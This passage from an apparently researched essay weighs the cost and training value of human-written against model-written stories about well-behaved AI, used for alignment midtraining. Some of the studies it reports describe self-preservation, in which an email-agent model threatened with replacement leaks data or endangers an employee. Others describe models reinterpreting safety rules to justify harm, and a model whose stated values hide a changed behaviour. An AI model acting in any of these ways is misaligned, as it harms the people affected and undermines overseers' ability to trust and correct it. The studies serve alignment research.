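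A buyer can estimate how much of a batch is AI-written without accusing anyone. Veselovsky and colleagues corrected their totals for the detector's mistakes using the formula flagged share = *f* + (*d* − *f*)*p*, where *d* is the share of AI text the detector catches, *f* is the share of human text it wrongly flags and *p* is the AI-written share of the batch. If a mediocre detector catches 80 per cent of AI text, wrongly flags 5 per cent of human text and flags 30 per cent of a batch, the AI-written share is (0.30 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or a third. Such an estimate is enough to justify changing platforms or contracts, provided the buyer has measured both error rates on similar writing.

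### Ways to prove authorship

Other ways to check authorship also cost money and have weaknesses. The costs below are rough assumptions.

| Method | Cost to the buyer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signed declaration | Almost nothing | A dishonest writer will sign it |
| Drafts and time-stamped files | A few hours for each disputed text, more with an outside expert | A model can also write drafts and notes |
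| Keystroke or screen records | Cheap software, plus time to review the records | Writers can retype text from another device |
| Interview | An hour or two of staff time per writer | A writer can study the text beforehand |
| Supervised writing | About $3,100 for the four-writer commission | Some people write badly while someone watches |
| Reputation | Years of repeat business | Useless with anonymous accounts |
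| Permission to use AI if disclosed | Human rates for some AI text | Writers can understate how much they used |

The Caine Prize combined several of these methods. It interviewed the author, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and an independent forensic investigator examined the files. According to the Caine Prize's *Press* page, the investigation found four drafts and up to 27 hours of writing and editing. This makes it unlikely that the author pasted in a finished story, but someone who spent many hours revising a model's draft could leave similar traces. The prize will require declarations about AI use from 2027.

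Keystroke records work best on short jobs. Xu and Malkin doubt that anyone would retype a chatbot's answers in a five-minute survey, since it would save no time. But a writer typing 40 words a minute can retype 25,000 words in about ten hours. If she spent another ten hours tidying the text, she would still earn $250 an hour. A buyer could look for the pauses, deletions and rearranged sentences that composing involves and retyping lacks. But an honest writer who dictates, as Nazir says he does, would have few keystrokes to show. Close monitoring may also drive away good writers, as the privacy complaints against data companies suggest.

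Supervision gives the strongest evidence. One person paid $25 an hour could watch all four writers through their 125 hours for $3,125, adding 16 per cent to the cost of the commission. A paid sample of two supervised hours per writer would cost less, about $370 in total, and the buyer would learn how each person writes and how fast. If someone who manages 200 words an hour under supervision delivers 25,000 words three days later, the buyer has good reason to ask for an explanation.

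A prize organiser can investigate thoroughly because it has to check only a handful of winners, while a dataset buyer uses nearly everything it accepts and so has more to check. A buyer with four writers can interview each of them and examine their drafts, but if it has 600 annotators who judge six items each, interviewing each one for an hour would cost far more than the annotations. This is a reason to hire fewer people for longer, though the dataset then depends more on each writer's habits.

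Reputation deters cheating only if buyers report it. Xu and Malkin think Prolific's complicated rules for rejecting work lead researchers to under-report suspected AI use, which would leave cheats with high approval rates. A false accusation can do serious harm where reputation matters most. Kundizeza told NPR that he had feared for his career, and that some readers still believe the detector's result.

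The remaining option is to permit AI and ask writers how they used it. Japan's Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award does this, much as Unslop did with fiction written entirely by models. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* reports that the Hoshi award's organisers counted 491 of 2,107 entries in the latest round as partly AI-created, and that three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. One had apparently used it only to name a fictional disease, while another had extensively rewritten material from ChatGPT. A dataset buyer would need to know which of these a writer had done, so asking only whether they used AI isn't enough.

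About half of the researchers who answered Velutharambath and colleagues' question on acceptable use thought AI help could be acceptable in some tasks, most often for polishing language. That seems reasonable for a specialist whose knowledge is better than their prose, but not for an annotator hired for their own judgement. Whether writers disclose AI help also depends on the price. If unaided text pays more than assisted text, writers still have a reason to hide their use of a model. Paying the same for both removes that reason, but the buyer then overpays for the assisted text.

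## What a useful token costs and what it adds to training

The rate a buyer pays writers is only part of what a dataset costs. The buyer also has to recruit the writers, read what they send and run the project, and then uses only some of the text. The cost per useful token counts all of this:

cost per useful token = (payments to writers + review + administration) / tokens used.

### A piece rate and a contest compared

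In the $20,000 commission, the four writers deliver 100,000 words, or about 133,000 tokens, at 20 cents a word. If the safety group also spends $1,500 on reviewers and $2,000 on finding writers and handling their contracts, the total is $23,500. It keeps 70 per cent of the text, or about 93,000 useful tokens, so each useful token costs 25 cents. Each useful word costs 34 cents, compared with the 20 cents a word the group pays the writers.

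A contest pays a fixed sum, so its cost per token depends mostly on how many entries the buyer can use. The AI Fables contest, for example, had $3,000 in main prizes. The calculation here assumes 35 stories of 4,000 words each, $1,400 for three judges to read every entry once at $50 an hour, and $2,000 for advertising and running the contest.

| Purchase | Writers' pay per useful word | Full cost per useful word | Full cost per useful token |
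|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate, 70% of text used | 29 cents | 34 cents | 25 cents |
| Contest, all 35 stories used | 2 cents | 5 cents | 3 cents |
| Contest, five stories used | 15 cents | 32 cents | 24 cents |
| Contest, three stories used | 25 cents | 53 cents | 40 cents |

On these assumptions, the contest is cheaper than the piece rate if at least five of the 35 stories are usable. It may have produced fewer than five, because the organiser wanted fables for human readers rather than examples of good conduct for a model.

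A contest looks cheap mostly because some entrants earn nothing. If entrants wrote 200 words an hour, 35 new stories would take 700 hours, and the prizes would average about $4 an hour.

### Documented prices

Licensing a finished book costs about as much per word as MIRI's story contracts did. In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000, split equally between author and publisher, to use a book for three years. For a book of 80,000 words, that is about 6 cents a word. The buyer gets edited prose immediately, but few existing books show an AI behaving well.

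Judgements are much cheaper from models than from people. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that human labels cost 8.3 cents each in a project on hate speech in TikTok comments, while labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost about 0.1 cents each. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a human preference judgement costs at least $1.30, while a pair of answers that one model writes and another judges costs 1 to 2 cents. The human figure is rough because they derived it from the $60,000 or more that Ganguli and colleagues spent on crowdworkers who tried to provoke harmful replies, which is a different task from comparing two finished answers.

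| Item | Date | Price | Price per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated story for MIRI | 2021–2024 | 3.3 to 6.7 cents a word | 2.5 to 5 cents |
| Licensed HarperCollins book | 2024 | $5,000 for three years | About 5 cents |
| One of Silverbook's model-written novels | 2025 | A few dollars for 100,000 words | About 0.002 cents |
| Model-written story that Horst thought good | 2026 | About $90 for 5,000 words | 1.4 cents |
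| Test question by a trained crowdworker | 2021 | $3.76, excluding graders | Not applicable |
| Expert question in Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | $200 in prizes per published question | Not applicable |
| Human preference judgement (Banerjee and colleagues) | 2022 | $1.30 to $1.55 | Not applicable |
| Model-made preference pair (Banerjee and colleagues) | 2026 | 1 to 2 cents | Not applicable |
| Human label for a comment | 2026 | 8.3 cents | Not applicable |
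| GPT-5.2 label for a comment | 2026 | 0.1 cents | Not applicable |

Most of these prices leave out review and administration. For model-written text, review can be almost the entire cost. Banerjee and colleagues spent about $16 having a small model generate roughly 105,000 conversations, then $1,053 having a larger model judge each pair of answers 32 times. Horst's stories cost hundreds of times as much per word as Silverbook's novels, partly because she paid for a more elaborate system and then rejected most of what it wrote.

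### The price of 500 million tokens

The case for buying large numbers of stories about well-behaved AI rests mainly on experiments by Tice and colleagues. They trained models that are small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models' rate of bad choices fell from 45 to 9 per cent on questions for which the researchers had generated matching documents, and from 40 to 6 per cent on questions from a safety textbook, for which they had generated none.

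Some of the benefit remained after post-training. When Tice and colleagues told the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Adding about 500 million tokens at midtraining alone produced most of the gain. The models scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on general ability. The tests offered only two options per question, and the researchers could afford only one training run for each condition.

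Five hundred million tokens is about 375 million words. Paying people to write them at the 3.3 to 6.7 cents a word that MIRI offered would cost $12.5 million to $25 million, before any review. A model could produce the same amount for about $11,000, at $3 for a 100,000-word book. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which would cost $50,000 at $2.50 an hour. Human writing for the midtraining stage would therefore have cost 250 to 500 times as much as the computing.

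That ratio is not unusual. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates that paying people to write the training data for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. The estimate is hypothetical, since no developer has commissioned a whole pretraining set, and is part of an argument about what developers owe the people whose writing they use.

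Zhu and Kang argue in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that post-training relies heavily on annotated data, often from experts. They cite Bloomberg's report that Scale AI's revenue was about $870 million in 2024 and that the company expected $2 billion in 2025. A data company's revenue is a loose guide to what any one model cost, because it combines many customers and kinds of work. But it shows that developers will pay large sums for human data when they think a model can't supply it.

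### Whether the effect lasts

Stories whose effect disappears in later training would be a poor use of $12.5 million. OpenAI's test used about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, which would have cost at least $8.5 million to buy from human writers. The documents still shifted multiple-choice answers in the expected direction. But in chat tests, models trained on documents about badly behaved AI usually did about as well as models trained on documents about well-behaved AI, and both did at least as well as models trained on neither.

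OpenAI's researchers suggest that the documents may simply make alignment a more prominent subject for the model. If so, a writer's care in portraying an admirable AI adds little, because any story about alignment would work about as well. The researchers left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, and they note that other kinds of text might work better.

Documents that explain principles have produced stronger results. Li and colleagues trained models on 41 million tokens of model-written text about a set of principles, then fine-tuned them on conversations that followed those principles. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent the replacement. The rate of misconduct fell from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Neither stage alone reduced misconduct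 nearly as much.

Midtraining also reduced the amount of fine-tuning data needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60. If people write the fine-tuning conversations, cheap model-written documents could therefore reduce the number of expensive conversations needed. The advantage shrank when the fine-tuning set was large and included written reasoning. The 41 million tokens are equivalent to about 30 million words, the amount MIRI once hoped to buy for $1 million.

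A small amount of bad data can undo a lot of midtraining. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, had models choose ships for trading voyages, either by the rules of a fair-minded charter or for profit. They midtrained a model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. They repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples changed to favour profit, and the figure fell to 13 per cent. In conversation, this second model still endorsed the charter about as often as the first, so a buyer who only talked to it would have missed the change.

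Midtraining was also a weak substitute for fine-tuning examples. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. Midtraining on all seven raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller one. The midtraining text included many examples of models following the rules in particular cases, and the gain shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the cases for those two clauses with general descriptions. If this holds more widely, a buyer should ask for stories in which an AI faces a specific decision rather than essays praising its character.

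The study closest to the animal-welfare contests found a large effect that faded with further training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on roughly 3,000 model-written documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. That model scored 77 per cent on their test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers with a similar message. After 2,500 examples of ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated subjects, the scores were 48 and 42 per cent, and after 5,000 they were practically equal. The document-trained model also had an advantage in the comparison, because it learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens.

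Brazilek and Tidmarsh work at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which co-organised Hyperstition for Good. CaML's *Our Research* describes the contest as an effort to build the first midtraining corpus for animals and digital minds. The study used documents that a model wrote from templates, so it doesn't show whether the contest's entries would work.

### Small sets and careful editing

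The amounts of text in these experiments differ by a factor of more than 100. The last column of the table gives the price of the same amount of human writing at MIRI's rates, excluding the cost of review.

| Training text | Tokens | Main result | Price from human writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, midtraining documents | 500 million | Most of the fall in bad choices | $12.5 million to $25 million |
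| OpenAI, same kind of documents | 340 million | No consistent gain in realistic tests | $8.5 million to $17 million |
| Baines and colleagues, documents about a charter | 190 million | 90% compliance, 13% after a small change in fine-tuning | $4.8 million to $9.5 million |
| Li and colleagues, documents about principles | 41 million | Misconduct down from 68% to 5% with fine-tuning | $1 million to $2 million |
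| Kutasov and colleagues, fictional stories | 30 million | Misconduct 1.3 to 3 times lower than without the stories | $750,000 to $1.5 million |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh, animal-welfare documents | 5 million | 77% against 40%, gone after more fine-tuning | $130,000 to $260,000 |
| Kutasov and colleagues, advice on dilemmas | 3 million | Misconduct close to zero | $75,000 to $150,000 |

The results come from different models and tests, so they can't be ranked. But within experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as about 85 million tokens of text that closely resembled the test. Training on the smaller set also led to better behavior in a broader assessment.

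Editing accounted for most of that success. A model drafted each reply, compared it with the relevant part of Claude's constitution, and rewrote it. In one series of tests, the rate of misconduct was 22 per cent before any of this training, 19 per cent after training on replies that hadn't been rewritten, and about 1 per cent after training on those that had. A buyer who cut the editing would have paid less per token but got almost no benefit.

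While training Gemini 3 Flash to have certain traits, Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly concluded that teams on a budget should save their best model for criticising and rewriting drafts. The team also spent many weeks of staff time on midtraining before it got good results, partly because early attempts damaged the model's general abilities. A buyer should count this work as administration, and its cost can easily exceed the price of the text.

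An expert's time may also be better spent on the principles than on the examples. Li and colleagues compared five bare rules with versions that explained the rules or split them into more detailed ones. Under the bare rules, one model reinterpreted its safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20 per cent of cases. This fell to 2 per cent with the explanations and 12 per cent with the more detailed rules. Any mistake in the principles is likely to spread to thousands of model-written texts, so paying several experts to revise a few thousand words could be worthwhile even at hundreds of dollars an hour.

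### People and models on the same budget

Banerjee and colleagues spent equal amounts on human and synthetic preference data and trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each. They scored each trained model by how often another model judged its answer better than a reference answer. For $100 they could buy 76 human examples or several thousand synthetic ones. At every budget up to $1,000, models trained on synthetic data scored at least as well as those trained on human data.

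The synthetic data stopped helping after a few hundred dollars and sometimes made a model worse, while human data kept improving the models. At $13,000, the best human set for general helpfulness overtook the best synthetic result in two of the three models. Human data never caught up with synthetic data on summarising. One model that could already summarise fairly well got worse after training on 230 human examples and needed about 6,000, at an estimated $7,800, to return to where it had started.

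The human datasets also varied widely. Training on one that inferred preferences from Reddit votes left every model worse at general helpfulness than no training did, perhaps partly because votes depend on a comment's visibility and humour and on the community's norms, as well as on how helpful the comment is.

These results favour starting with synthetic data, but a model judge might prefer prose that resembles its own. Two of the researchers judged 50 comparisons for each task and agreed with the model judge about as often as with each other. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. The synthetic text came from an 8-billion-parameter model, and a better model might have raised the limit on what synthetic data could achieve.

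Splitting the budget didn't help either. Banerjee and colleagues tried spending 95 to 99 per cent of a $13,000 budget on human examples and the rest on synthetic ones, and on average no mixture beat the better source alone.

People and models seem to work well together when people set the standard and models apply it. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built reward models, which score answers in place of a human judge during training. Their starting model averaged 71 points across several tests. Adding new preference data filtered by language models raised that average by 0.1 points, while data filtered by people raised it by 2.3. Language models did better when the researchers showed them similar examples that people had already judged.

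The annotators also needed help. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, they added 0.4 points. With model-written guidelines for each item they added 1.1, and with search engines and AI assistants as well they added 3.2. The annotators had to make the final decision themselves. The researchers then used these human judgements to guide the automatic filtering of millions of other pairs. The researchers don't compare the methods at equal cost, and the filtering models are now old, so the human advantage may have shrunk.

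### The case for stories written by people

None of these comparisons involves stories about AI conduct. Nobody appears to have trained models on human-written and model-written versions of such stories at equal cost, so the arguments for paying people rest on indirect evidence.

Variety is the most practical of them. Google DeepMind's team wanted its model to ask for clarification when a request was vague. Each training example looked sensible, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Its model-written documents also repeatedly used one plot, in which a character who distrusts the AI has a sudden change of heart. Thirty-five authors would probably use more varied plots.

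However, software can find much of this repetition. The team had a model look for recurring patterns in batches of text and then count how often each appeared in a larger sample of the dataset. Repetition may even be useful. Brazilek and Tidmarsh reused phrases such as "welfare considerations" across many subjects because they expected this to strengthen the association they wanted. A buyer may need varied situations more than varied wording, and a long list of situations is much cheaper to commission than the same number of stories.

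Literary quality is another possible advantage. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which model-written stories were three to ten times less likely than professional authors' work to pass an expert evaluation. The models in that study are now well out of date, and better fiction isn't necessarily better training text.

Quality is also hard to buy when a machine judges it. Xia and colleagues tested existing reward models and language models on picking the story that people preferred from sets of four. The best model was right 66 per cent of the time, and reward models tended to favour model-written stories over human ones. This gives some support to Contreras Malagón's complaint about the compassion score in Hyperstition for Good. A buyer who pays for human stories and then filters them with such a score may discard the ones that were worth paying for.

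Some people also worry that a capable model will recognise that praise of AI is synthetic and give it little weight. Kutasov and colleagues' results are some evidence against this, because their model-written stories improved behaviour despite being plainly fictional. Stronger models may respond differently. A buyer who wants authentic text also has to verify that people wrote it, which adds to the cost of review.

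Another argument for paying people to write stories is legitimacy. Even if their stories train a model no better than model-written ones, the people who live with AI systems arguably deserve some influence over how those systems behave, and a story can express values that a choice between two answers can't. But the influence may be tiny, since thirty-five stories of 4,000 words would make up less than 0.04 per cent of a 500-million-token midtraining set. Entrants to an online writing contest are also unlikely to represent the public. Paying a broad group of people to discuss and amend the principles from which models write the stories would probably give them more influence for the same money, though it would lose some of the detail in stories they wrote themselves.

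A direct test of human stories with 3 million tokens would cost about $760,000 at the full piece-rate cost of 34 cents a useful word. The same sum would buy about 42 million words of model-written fiction at Horst's price and about 25 billion at Silverbook's, so the result of an equal-budget comparison could depend on how much is spent on selecting the synthetic stories. If a test used only the 93,000 useful tokens from the $20,000 commission and found no effect, the reason might just be that there was too little text.

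A cheaper experiment would use the human stories as examples for a model to imitate. One group would spend $23,500 on commissioned stories and have a model write 3 million tokens in the same style. The other would spend the same amount to have experts select and edit the model's own stories, then use those as the examples. Researchers would train several copies of a model on each set and test them on situations that appear in neither, both before and after further ordinary fine-tuning. The writing and editing would cost $47,000 in total, plus computing.
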